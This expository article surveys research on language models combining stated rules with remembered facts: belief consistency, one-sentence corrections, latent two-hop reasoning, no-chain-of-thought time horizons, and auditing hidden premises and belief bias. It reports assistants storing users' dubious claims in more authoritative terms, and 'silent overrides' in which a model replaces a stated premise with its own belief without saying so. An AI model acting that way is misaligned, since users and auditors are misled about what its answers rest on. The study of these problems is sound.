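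Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, used the same data for a more demanding test. They trained a smaller version of RoBERTa to judge pairs of statements such as "A viper is a vertebrate" and "A viper has a brain". When the network got the first statement right, it got the second right 85.6% of the time. The inference also works in reverse. If all vertebrates have brains and vipers don't, then vipers aren't vertebrates. But when the network's answer to the second statement implied that the first was false, the network called the first false only 16.5% of the time.

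This is a harsh test, because the input didn't state the rule that vertebrates have brains, and a network that lacked the rule couldn't be expected to be consistent. Still, the result suggests that "belief" overstates what these networks have. Hase and colleagues also adjusted the network's parameters until it accepted category statements it had wrongly rejected. Its accuracy on the statements that followed from them rose from 58.3% to 75.5%. This is better evidence that one answer depends on another than a correlation between the two, but the network still got about a quarter of the consequences wrong.

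### Counting band members

Hypernyms are common knowledge, and models learn them well in pretraining. Talmor and colleagues also tried a skill that models don't seem to learn in pretraining, using much more obscure facts. For example, the input might state that The Beatles has four members and name some of them, and the hypothesis names another person. The program took these facts, and others about children, company founders and capital cities, from the database Wikidata.

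If the input already names all four members, any further name must be wrong, so the network can answer by counting. It scored 99.7% on these examples. If the input names only some of the members, the network also needs stored knowledge of whether the person in the hypothesis was in the band. The explicit knowledge raised its accuracy on these examples from 64.1% to 73%.

Two reviewers of the paper by Talmor and colleagues doubted that the network was really counting. One suggested that it might just be detecting that Mick Jagger's name is unlike the names of the Beatles, and proposed removing the sentence that gives the size of the band. In the published version, removing this sentence from the test examples cut accuracy from 73% to 64.4%, about the same as with no explicit knowledge, so the network did use the number. It also needed distractors, which were sentences about other bands, in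 the training data to learn what to count. Without them, it just counted sentences.

The other reviewer proposed listing someone who was never in the band. Talmor and colleagues tested this too and found that the network counted the listed members whether or not they were real. If the input gives Mick Jagger as one of the four Beatles, the list is full, and the network rejects the claim that the omitted real member was in the band. This follows correctly from the stated premises. But a person would notice that Jagger doesn't belong, whereas the network didn't use its stored knowledge of the band to check the list. Nothing in its training required such a check, since every listed fact in the training data was true.

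Stating a fact that the network lacks helps more than repeating one it already has. In a further experiment, Talmor and colleagues ranked the members of each band by the probability the network assigned to their membership, then listed either the least or the most probable members first. With a quarter of the members listed, starting with the least probable gave 5.5 points higher accuracy. With three quarters listed, the advantage was 2.7 points, and accuracy was around 90% in either order.

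### Mixing the skills

A question may need several skills at once. Talmor and colleagues wrote 185 questions by hand that required combinations of hypernyms, counting, and comparisons of size, age or date, choosing only ones that RoBERTa got wrong when given only the hypothesis. A network trained on hypernyms, counting, RuleTaker and Twenty Questions together scored 85.4%, compared with 62.7% after training on hypernyms alone and 66.5% on counting alone.

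The combined network scored 84.0% on questions that needed both hypernyms and counting, 81.8% on hypernyms with sizes, and 73.9% on hypernyms with ages or dates. One reviewer of Talmor and colleagues' paper considered this the weakest part of the evidence because the test was small, and asked for the variation across repeated runs. The percentages match 21 out of 25, 18 out of 22 and 17 out of 23 correct answers, so one more wrong answer would lower each score by about four points.

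Talmor and colleagues also varied the words in fixed templates. In one, the input includes the rules that physical entities consist of matter and that matter contains a certain particle, while energy and abstract things do not. The network has to judge whether a frog, a river, light or magnetism contains the particle. Its accuracy was 25.0% from the hypothesis alone and 96.9% with these rules. To reach the higher accuracy, the network had to supply the facts that a frog is a physical entity and light is energy.

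### Correcting a model with one sentence

These results suggested a new way to fix a model's mistakes by adding a sentence to the input, as in the whale example, instead of retraining the model. If the system stores the sentence and retrieves it later, the same correction should also help with dolphins and bats. Talmor and colleagues described this as a form of learning from a single example. One reviewer of their paper objected that the model learns nothing in the usual sense, because its parameters stay the same and the correction works only while the sentence is in the input.

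Changing the parameters can have unintended effects. When Hase and colleagues reversed the network's judgement of one statement at a time, other judgements also changed, for no reason they could see. In the data from *Leap-Of-Thought*, the worst 5% of these edits each made at least 2,752 correct answers wrong, out of 8,642 statements. A sentence in the input is much easier to inspect and remove than a change to the parameters.

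But the user first needs to know which sentence to add. *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022) describes TeachMe, a system that shows the user its premises. TeachMe generates a short argument for each possible answer and discards it if the network classifies any premise as false. The user sees the best-scoring argument and can reject a premise or supply a missing one. TeachMe stores these corrections as sentences. For each new question, a keyword search retrieves up to five of the stored sentences. The system adds them to the input and tries to generate an argument starting from each.

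One correction may not be enough to change TeachMe's answer. In one example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny, and TeachMe says yes, because a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that pennies are made of copper. TeachMe still says yes, this time because magnets attract copper. It changes its answer only when the user rejects this premise too, which the user could do only because TeachMe had written it out.

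Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first simulated a user who supplied the key fact for every training question that TeachMe got wrong. Accuracy on new questions rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on one science dataset and from 73.6% to 75.9% on another. These final scores were only 1.8 points higher than the network's scores when it answered directly without giving an argument (75.2% and 74.1%). The gain was larger with eight real users. After they corrected TeachMe on five questions, its accuracy on 26 others rose from 38% to 55%, though these questions depended on the same five facts and came from a set that was difficult for TeachMe.

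In 27 of 50 remaining errors, the needed fact was in TeachMe's memory but the search missed it. In another 12, the fact was absent, and in the other 11, TeachMe had the fact but produced a bad argument or chose a wrong one. Of 50 answers that changed from wrong to right, 12 did so by accident, after TeachMe found an irrelevant fact and built an incoherent argument on it. Irrelevant facts could also make a right answer wrong. After a user taught it that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns, TeachMe retrieved this fact for a question about which animal breathes with gills and changed its answer from salmon to penguins.

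Better search doesn't guarantee that a model will use what the search finds. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, placed a correction next to an outdated text and asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, questions that required combining two facts. He kept only questions that the model got right from a fully corrected text and wrong from the outdated one. The model used a single realistic correction on about a third of these questions, and on less than a tenth when he added more revisions, up to 512. The best method he tried with many revisions was a search that always ranked the right correction first, but the model's accuracy was still at least 64 points lower than when it read the whole corrected text. The model used a correction more than nine times in ten if the sentence named the question it answered, but it adopted false corrections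 worded this way almost as readily.

Corrections also differ in how hard they are for a model to use. The sentence about mammals fills a gap, while "A magnet cannot attract copper" contradicts something the network had treated as true. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) compared these cases by testing GPT-4o and GPT-5 on yes/no questions about causes. The models scored at least 90% when the stated premise agreed with what they knew, between 60% and 75% when it added something new, and near chance when it contradicted their knowledge.

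In one example of the middle case, the model is told that excessive rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables, then asked whether excessive rain improves his health. The expected answer is yes, but someone thinking of floods could reasonably say no, so some of the "errors" may be disagreements about the question. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised its score on added information to about 90% but barely helped with contradictions. The improvement on added information fits the finding in *Leap-Of-Thought* that training makes models much more reliable at combining stated information with what they already know.

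A model may also accept a stated fact for one task and abandon it under questioning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, gave Llama 3.3 70B persuasive instructions containing false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used these facts in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. When the researchers told it to examine its beliefs or had another model argue with it, it often went back to what it had learned in training. That was better here because the facts were false, but a true correction could be lost in the same way. Training the new fact into the parameters isn't a sure remedy either. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a model trained to accept that Japan's official language is Swedish. While reasoning,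 the model recalled this and then changed it back to Japanese.

Repeated feedback helps, up to a point. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each wrong answer, a second model that could see the correct solution explained the mistake without revealing the answer. Accuracy rose quickly at first and then levelled off. On competition mathematics, even the best models ended 15 to 25% below what they could have reached by using all of the feedback, mostly because they failed to act on feedback that was clear and accurate. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports more encouraging results. On realistic examples, a large model fixed the problem in its answer 70% of the time without feedback and 89% with it, while a small model improved from 26% to 53%.

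The difficulty grows when users supply a whole body of new knowledge. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 long inputs, written by experts, with material that models would not have seen in training, such as the laws of an imaginary country or the manual for a new product. The ten models tested solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Ignoring the input was one of the main causes of failure. These tasks involve far more than a single added rule, and stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are weak evidence of whether a current model would accept the sentence about mammals.

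Talmor and colleagues warned that users might teach a system false rules, so someone would have to monitor what it stored. This is now a practical problem for personal assistants that keep notes between conversations. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen models by having simulated users make questionable claims, then asking related questions in a new conversation. Answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the assistant had saved it, compared with 35.6% where it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the assistant saved the claim in more authoritative terms than the user had used.

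Newer models did much better. Depending on which program ran the assistant, GPT-5.5 relied on the claims in 53% or 71% of runs, and GPT-6-Sol in 13% or 15%. Mao and colleagues also tried several remedies on another model, MiniMax-M3. Editing the saved note worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation, but reliance on the claim fell only from 36.3% to 30.3% with one program and from 37.9% to 31.6% with the other.

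## How well do recent models combine remembered facts without writing out the steps?

In the whale example, the input supplies the rule and the model has to remember only one fact. If the input supplies neither premise, the model has to recall both and combine them. Researchers study this with *two-hop questions*, which take two facts to answer, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The first fact, called the *intermediate fact*, is that John Lennon performed the song, and the second is that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Neither the question nor the answer mentions Lennon.

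Suppose x is the song, f gives a song's performer and g gives a person's spouse. The model has to get from x to f(x), and then to g(f(x)). It can write out both steps before answering, which is called a *chain of thought*. If it answers only "Yoko Ono", any combining happens inside the network, which is called *latent reasoning*.

Knowing both facts is not enough to get the answer right. The *compositionality gap* is the share of questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both of the separate questions correctly:

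gap = 1 − (both facts and the combination right) / (both facts right).

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap on four tasks, such as going from a book to its author's year of birth, or from an English word to the Spanish for its opposite. The gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) and 39% for the largest (405 billion). The largest model did no better than the one with 70 billion, so size alone may not close the gap.

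### Right answers without reasoning

A model can answer correctly without combining facts. Asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it might say "Yoko Ono" because it memorised the connection from the many documents that mention both her and the song, without using the fact that John Lennon performed it. A model can also guess. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might say "the United States" because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

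Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a set of questions that excludes both shortcuts as far as possible. To limit memorised answers, they searched large text collections and dropped questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. To limit guessing, they gave each model incomplete versions of each question, for example without the person's name, and didn't count the question if the model still answered correctly.

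On questions without shortcuts, GPT-4o got only 7.6% right when it had to answer immediately, compared with 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning. It evidently knew the facts but could rarely combine them without writing out the steps. Including questions with shortcuts made scores for immediate answers about three times as high. The best models scored over 80% when the intermediate fact was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year.

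Khandelwal and Pavlick measured a gap of 49% for GPT-4o, so it combined facts about half the time on their tasks. Part of the difference from 7.6% must come from the tasks, which included translation and simple arithmetic. Shortcuts may also contribute, because Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't filter them out in the same way. For some correct answers, they found no trace of the intermediate fact inside the network, as one would expect if the model had used a shortcut.

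Filtering can't guarantee that two facts never appeared together in a model's training data, because nobody can check every document that might be in it and a search can miss paraphrases. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts.

### Invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, made up 693 pairs of facts about fictional people. In one pair, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The two-hop question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

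The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 30 phrasings of each fact. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers then tested the models on the other 243 pairs, whose facts the models had learned separately but never seen combined.

All four models could recall the separate facts, and they answered most of the two-hop questions correctly when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues could also check the probabilities that the two open models assigned to cities, and the right city was about as likely as a random one from the test set.

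One possible reason is that the input passes through the network's layers only once, from bottom to top. If the network looks up Russ's wife, Hay, in a high layer and Hay's birthplace in a low one, it identifies Hay too late to look up where she was born. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs should be in the right order by luck, and accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 by training the marriages into the lower layers and the birthplaces into higher ones, but accuracy stayed near chance. They then rewarded the network for representing Hay in a middle layer whenever a question referred to Russ's spouse. It learned to do this for the training questions, but not for new ones.

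The models did better when the two facts appeared in the same training document. Their success there is weaker evidence of reasoning, since the network can learn to connect Russ and Showing directly from a document that mentions one and then the other. Llama 3 could also answer some questions without fine-tuning when the prompt contained both facts, mixed with ten other pairs of facts.

The most informative experiment combined an invented fact with a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked about the language's creator or release year, which the model could have learned only in pretraining. They used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, covering programming languages, countries and other kinds of things. The model recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about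 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of these two-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps. If it succeeded only where it knew the real fact, it answered about 30% of the questions it had the knowledge to answer.

No document could have linked a fictional person to the creator of Scala, so this is good evidence that the model combined the facts. It is also the experiment closest to a user supplying a new rule that the model has to connect with what it already knows.

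However, this experiment differs from the whale example in two important ways. Balesni and colleagues put the new fact into the model's parameters instead of its input, and the steps come in the opposite order. Llama 3 had to start from a new fact about Nadia and then recall an old one about Scala, whereas the whale question starts from an old fact and then applies the new rule. The RoBERTa network in *Leap-Of-Thought* scored 88.8% on questions like the whale one, but it had trained on thousands of similar questions and only had to choose between "true" and "false".

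### Why knowing both facts isn't enough

Balesni and colleagues suspected that the trouble comes from how a network represents the intermediate answer. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but when it learns where Hay was born, it learns to use "Hay" as an input. A two-hop question requires "Hay" to be both, and a representation suited to one may not suit the other. Writing out "Hay" removes the problem because the name then becomes an ordinary input.

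Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for something similar by training a small eight-layer network from scratch. Their world had 2,000 things, represented by symbols, and 40,000 facts connecting them. The network trained on every fact separately and on 273,600 two-hop questions. However, 5% of the facts never occurred in any two-hop training question. They then tested new questions according to which of the two facts the network had practised using in this way. They also tested a *looped* network, which passes its activations through the same layers twice:

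| Practised in two-hop questions | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts | perfect | 100% |
| Only the second fact | improved late in training | 97% |
| Only the first fact | near chance | 97% |
| Neither fact | near chance | 84% |

The standard network could use an unpractised fact for the first step but not for the second. Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced this to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. When the network answers a one-step question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the intermediate answer and the upper layers have to look up a second fact, which they never learned to do from training on separate facts. A looped network can look up the second fact on its second pass, using the same layers that found the first.

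This may also explain the results of Balesni and colleagues. In their tests with invented facts only, the network had never practised using Hay's birthplace as a second step, whereas real facts about Scala probably appear in pretraining in many sentences that require more than one step. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied a tiny network and a world of symbols. Looping helped less on questions written in ordinary English, where their looped network scored 79% when only the first fact was practised and 66% when neither was.

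The training objective also affects how well models combine facts. Language models learn to predict every word of a text, but many experiments on two-hop questions train a network to predict only the answer. Zhang and Chen (2026) compared the two objectives in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. In a sentence such as "Ann's mother's birthplace is Leeds", a network trained on every word has to predict "birthplace" after "Ann's mother's", which it can do without working out who Ann's mother is.

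Zhang and Chen built two separate worlds of 500 things each and trained networks on all the facts in both. The two-hop sentences in the training data all came from one world, and the test questions came from the other. A standard eight-layer network and two looped designs answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly, whichever way they were trained. They then designed a looped network called Baton-Q₀, which turns the intermediate answer back into the form of an ordinary input word before the second pass. When it was trained to predict only answers, it reached 99% accuracy and stayed there. When it was trained to predict every word, its accuracy peaked at an average of 78% and then fell to 49%.

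At the end of training, the network still recalled all of the separate facts in the second world and usually found the right intermediate answer, but it had become worse at the second step. In a version of the experiment with adjusted training targets, this decline disappeared when the network no longer had to predict the other words in two-hop sentences. Zhang and Chen don't know how predicting those words damages the second step, and they used only one sentence template, so it's hard to tell how much of this applies to large models.

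A plain looped network failed here, although one had done very well for Zhang, Wang and colleagues. One likely reason is that their training data had about seven two-hop questions for each fact used in those questions, while Zhang and Chen's had two.

Ordinary text also seems to provide little useful practice, at least for smaller models. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. He then gave them three people's years of birth and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked when Bob was born. The prompt contained all the facts, so the models didn't need to remember any. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Nearly all the models scored within five points of that, and even the best 8-billion-parameter models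 reached only about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

The same models found a directly stated year at least 99% of the time, so the extra step was the problem. Allen-Zhu recommends putting examples of such reasoning into the training data early, since the skill may be hard to add later. These models had only been pretrained, though, and were much smaller than today's leading ones.

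### How many steps recent models can manage

Larger and newer models do much better. In a test from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without written reasoning. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions.

The questions connect facts that people would rarely mention together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" One three-hop question asks for the state flower of the US state whose place in the order of joining the union equals the age at which Pushkin died. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 knew 99.7% of the facts separately and answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could write out its reasoning, so the facts themselves were not the difficulty.

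Gemini's scores depended partly on *filler tokens*, which are extra text with no information about the question. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop ones. The network computes activations at each filler token, so it can do more computation before it has to answer. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler also raised Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics from 45% to 51%, but that models from before 2024 could not benefit from it.

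Gemini 3 Pro's scores are less certain because the model has no setting to turn reasoning off. To work around this, the test supplied the beginning of the model's answer and counted a response as wrong if it came back with any reasoning. Gemini may sometimes have reasoned in writing anyway, with the service relaying its responses leaving this out. The person who ran the test put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10%. The near-chance results on four-hop questions are some evidence against it, because a model writing out its steps should have been able to answer many of those too. The workaround could also have lowered Gemini's scores, since it was an unusual way to use the model.

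Models combine facts more easily when they can read them than when they must remember them. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models with reasoning turned off on chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, such as the director of *Jaws* and the director's year of birth. They removed chains that offered obvious shortcuts, and when testing memory they used only chains whose individual facts the model knew. With two facts, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered between 37% and 64% correctly from memory. With four or more, none answered more than 12% correctly.

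When the prompt stated the facts, with invented names so that memory couldn't help, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of three-hop ones. Accuracy fell quickly as the number of facts increased. Kimi, the best of the three, scored 81% with four facts, 58% with five and 29% with six. How well models combine facts given in the prompt also depends on the task. When Detkov and colleagues gave the same models a list of connections among 50 to 60 labelled points, they could nearly always name a point one step from a given start, but could name one exactly two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time, perhaps because this also requires ruling out closer points.

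The models did best when the prompt included the facts with real names. With six facts, they scored between 36% and 71%, compared with at most 29% with invented names and 6% from memory alone. They may have used memory to fill in where they lost track of the text, but real names might also be easier to follow. Neither the real-name nor the invented-name version matches the whale example, because the prompt contains every premise in both.

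OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can apparently handle longer chains from memory. In September 2026, Subramani gave Astra and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 prompts with instructions to answer immediately, and ran each at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported that neither model had used any reasoning tokens. One group of questions asks for a chemical element whose atomic number is the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom the airport in Belgrade is named. Subramani made the question harder by describing Belgrade less and less directly:

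| How the question identifies Belgrade | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| As the last national capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each row adds a fact that the model has to recall. Subramani estimated that Astra could manage four or five steps and Sol two or three. The test was informal, and he chose these examples because they were instructive, but Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. He made up many of the questions himself, so memorised answers are unlikely, though a model might still be able to skip a step in some of them.

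Subramani suspected that Astra does so well because it is a looped network. This would fit the results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, since looping gives a model another chance to look up facts after it has found an intermediate answer. But Raschka still described the details of Astra's architecture as rumours that same month, and a larger model or different training data could also explain its performance.

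### Measuring the limit

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors, measures silent reasoning by human working time rather than by number of steps. A model's *time horizon* is how long people typically need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. On 43 sets of tasks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge, GPT-5.5's horizon without written reasoning was about three minutes. Frontier models' horizons have doubled roughly every year since 2019, although the data are consistent with a doubling time between 167 and 691 days. The three-minute figure is approximate because some of the tasks tested factual recall and Claude estimated many of the human times.

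At that rate, the horizon would have reached about seven minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra passed this in 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that its horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes, and reports much higher scores than before on sequential tasks, including chains of lookups. The estimate is uncertain because many of the tasks were too easy for Astra, which scored 98% or more on 10 of the 37 benchmarks.

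A model with a long time horizon may still be unable to combine a long list of remembered facts. Subramani thought that, apart from a few puzzles, the questions Astra failed would take people who knew the relevant facts under two minutes to answer. Chains of facts are unusually hard to combine without writing out the steps because each lookup depends on the result of the one before it. The number of facts a model can chain this way has grown from about two to four or five in the best case, and researchers can find the point where a model fails by adding one fact at a time.

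## Why are answers that draw on unstated knowledge harder to audit?

As models get better at combining facts without stating them, more of their answers can rest on premises that nobody sees. An audit has to establish which premises an answer used, whether they are true, and whether the conclusion follows from them. All three checks are manageable when the input contains every premise, but they become difficult when even one is missing.

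### Auditing the whale

Suppose the input is "A mammal has a belly button. A whale is a mammal", and the model answers that a whale has a belly button. An auditor can check that the conclusion follows by translating the sentences into logic and running a *formal solver*, a program that searches for proofs. The auditor can check that the premises are true by looking them up. It is harder to find out which premises the model used, but the auditor can delete a sentence and see whether the answer changes, as Clark and colleagues did with RuleTaker.

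Without the sentence "A whale is a mammal", the solver finds no proof, so a correct answer fails the audit. If the auditor adds the sentence, the solver will then find a proof, but this only checks the auditor's reconstruction of the argument. Looking the sentence up can confirm that it is true, but the model may have assumed something else. The auditor also can't test the premise by deleting it, because it was never in the input.

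The trouble comes from two relations that are easy to confuse. Let R be the stated rules, h the answer and S a set of unstated premises. S *justifies* h if

R ∪ S ⊨ h,

which means that R and S together entail h. The model *used* S if S played a part in the computation that produced h. Anyone who knows some logic can check whether S justifies the answer, without ever seeing the model. Whether the model used S is a fact about one run of one network. "A whale is a mammal" can justify an answer that the model simply remembered, and a model can use "A whale is a fish" even though it justifies nothing here.

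### Why it is hard to tell which premises a model used

Many different premises can justify the same answer. Instead of classing whales as mammals directly, a model might use the premises that whales are cetaceans and that cetaceans are mammals. It might also bypass the rule that mammals have belly buttons, and use the fact that whale calves grow attached to their mothers by an umbilical cord, or a memorized sentence about whale navels. All of these lead to "true", but they would lead to different answers elsewhere. A platypus is a mammal that hatches from an egg, so a model that relied on the mammal rule would answer that it has a belly button, while one that relied on umbilical cords would answer that it doesn't. An auditor who has seen only the whale answer can't predict which answer the model would give for the platypus.

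Deleting a stated rule may also change nothing, because the model already knows it. Let e be 1 if the input contains the rule and m be 1 if the model remembers enough to answer without it. If either is sufficient, the model answers "true" whenever

e ∨ m = 1.

When m is 1, the answer stays the same whatever e is. The model may never have used the rule, or it may have used the rule when it was present and relied on memory once it was removed. The RuleTaker networks sometimes kept their answer after a sentence necessary for the proof was removed, even though their facts were invented. With real facts, we should expect this often, and more often in models that know more.

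The input can contain a premise that justifies an answer even though the model didn't use it. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" and answers "Paris" when asked for the capital. The model would also have answered "Paris" after reading a sentence about snow. A check that compares answers with documents will pass this answer, but it can't show whether the model needed the document.

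Finally, a false belief can produce a right answer by luck. If a model believes that whales are fish and that fish have belly buttons, it will answer "true" about whales. The belief test in *Leap-Of-Thought* gives some idea of how common this might be. From the network's accuracy and the estimated shares of examples with one wrong belief (28%) or two (3%), we can work out what share of its correct answers came with at least one false belief:

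(0.28 × 0.70 + 0.03 × 0.13) / 0.888 ≈ 0.23.

This is an upper limit on lucky answers of this kind, because the network's other belief was often correct and may have been enough. But an auditor who checked only the verdicts would have passed all of them.

### When a belief overrides a stated rule

A hidden premise can also displace a stated one. Take the argument "All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk". The conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. A model that rejects the argument has probably let its knowledge of whales override the first premise. If the answer doesn't mention this, it is a *silent override*. Silent overrides can do more harm when the premise is a new dosage limit or an unusual contract clause, because the reader would assume that the model had applied it.

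Psychologists call the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable *belief bias*. The whale argument is one of the examples that Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, use to explain it. They gave 14 models 160 *syllogisms*, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and measured

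belief bias = accuracy where logic and belief agree − accuracy where they conflict.

Of the 14 models, 12 scored higher where logic and belief agreed than where they conflicted, and the mean gap was 10.8 points. The strongest models showed almost no bias. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% where the two agreed and 98.6% where they conflicted, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 85.3% and 53.6%.

Much of the average has another explanation, however. Half of the syllogisms used nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues counted nonsense conclusions as unbelievable. It follows from their totals that 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, compared with only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group. A model that rejected every argument without reading it would score 78% on one group and 26% on the other, a "bias" of 52 points. More generally, if a model accepts a share r of the valid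 arguments and rejects a share s of the invalid ones, regardless of content, its expected gap is

0.52 × (s − r).

The last column of this table applies the formula to some of the models:

| Model | Logic and belief agree | Logic and belief conflict | Gap | Gap expected without belief bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 31.6 | about 23 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 28.0 | about 30 |
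| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 7.9 | about 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 98.6% | 1.4 | about 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | about −25 |

Llama accepted only 46.7% of the valid arguments, so most of its gap probably comes from a general tendency to call arguments invalid. Gemma accepted 93% of the valid arguments but also more than half of the invalid ones. This tendency to answer "valid" hid a bias of around 11 points. Across all 14 models, the average falls from 10.8 points to about 4. The true figure for ordinary sentences may be higher, since belief can't affect an argument about made-up things like blargs.

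Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided this problem by comparing valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid with invalid. When it had to answer immediately, Qwen2.5-32B accepted every valid argument with a plausible conclusion but only 60.9% of those with an implausible one. It rejected 98.0% of the invalid arguments with implausible conclusions and 67.5% of those with plausible ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the two differences to get the *content effect*, another name for this kind of bias:

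½ × [(100 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 34.8 points.

This model was heavily biased. When it wrote out its reasoning before answering, the effect fell to 9.6 points. The same change reduced the effect for Qwen3-14B from 21.3 points to 1.4.

To find the cause inside the models, they averaged the activations for arguments that a model judged valid and subtracted the average for those it judged invalid, which gave a vector for "validity". They built a vector for "plausibility" in the same way from single statements that the model judged true or false. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The similarity between validity and harmlessness, or between validity and being a hypernym, was close to zero. Adding or subtracting the plausibility vector while a model was judging validity could reverse its verdict. A different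 vector, the average activation on the validity task minus the average on the plausibility task, cut Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 34.8 points to 7.2 without lowering its accuracy.

This is good evidence that the two judgements share some machinery, but it doesn't fully explain the bias, because written reasoning removed most of the content effect while the vectors stayed about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the models mix up the two judgements because most valid arguments in ordinary text also have true premises, so training offers few examples of valid reasoning from false premises.

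In early 2026, SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, asked entrants to remove the content effect. In one practice argument, the premises are that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. Some subtasks covered 12 languages, and some added irrelevant premises and required entrants to identify which premises the conclusion needed.

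At least nine of the 35 entries on the basic English test scored 100% with no content effect. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them. In that system, Gemini 3 Flash rewrites each argument in a standard form such as "All B are A", and an ordinary program then looks up whether arguments of that form are valid. Without that program, Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%, with a content effect of 2.1 points.

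Even that small effect may be noise. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, calculated what a completely unbiased model would show if it made its mistakes at random. With accuracy a and N arguments in each of the four groups, its expected content effect is

200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

The English test had about 48 arguments per group, which gives about 2.0 points for a model with Gemini's accuracy. In simulations by Kartáč and colleagues, only four submissions to this subtask had a content effect that chance could not easily explain.

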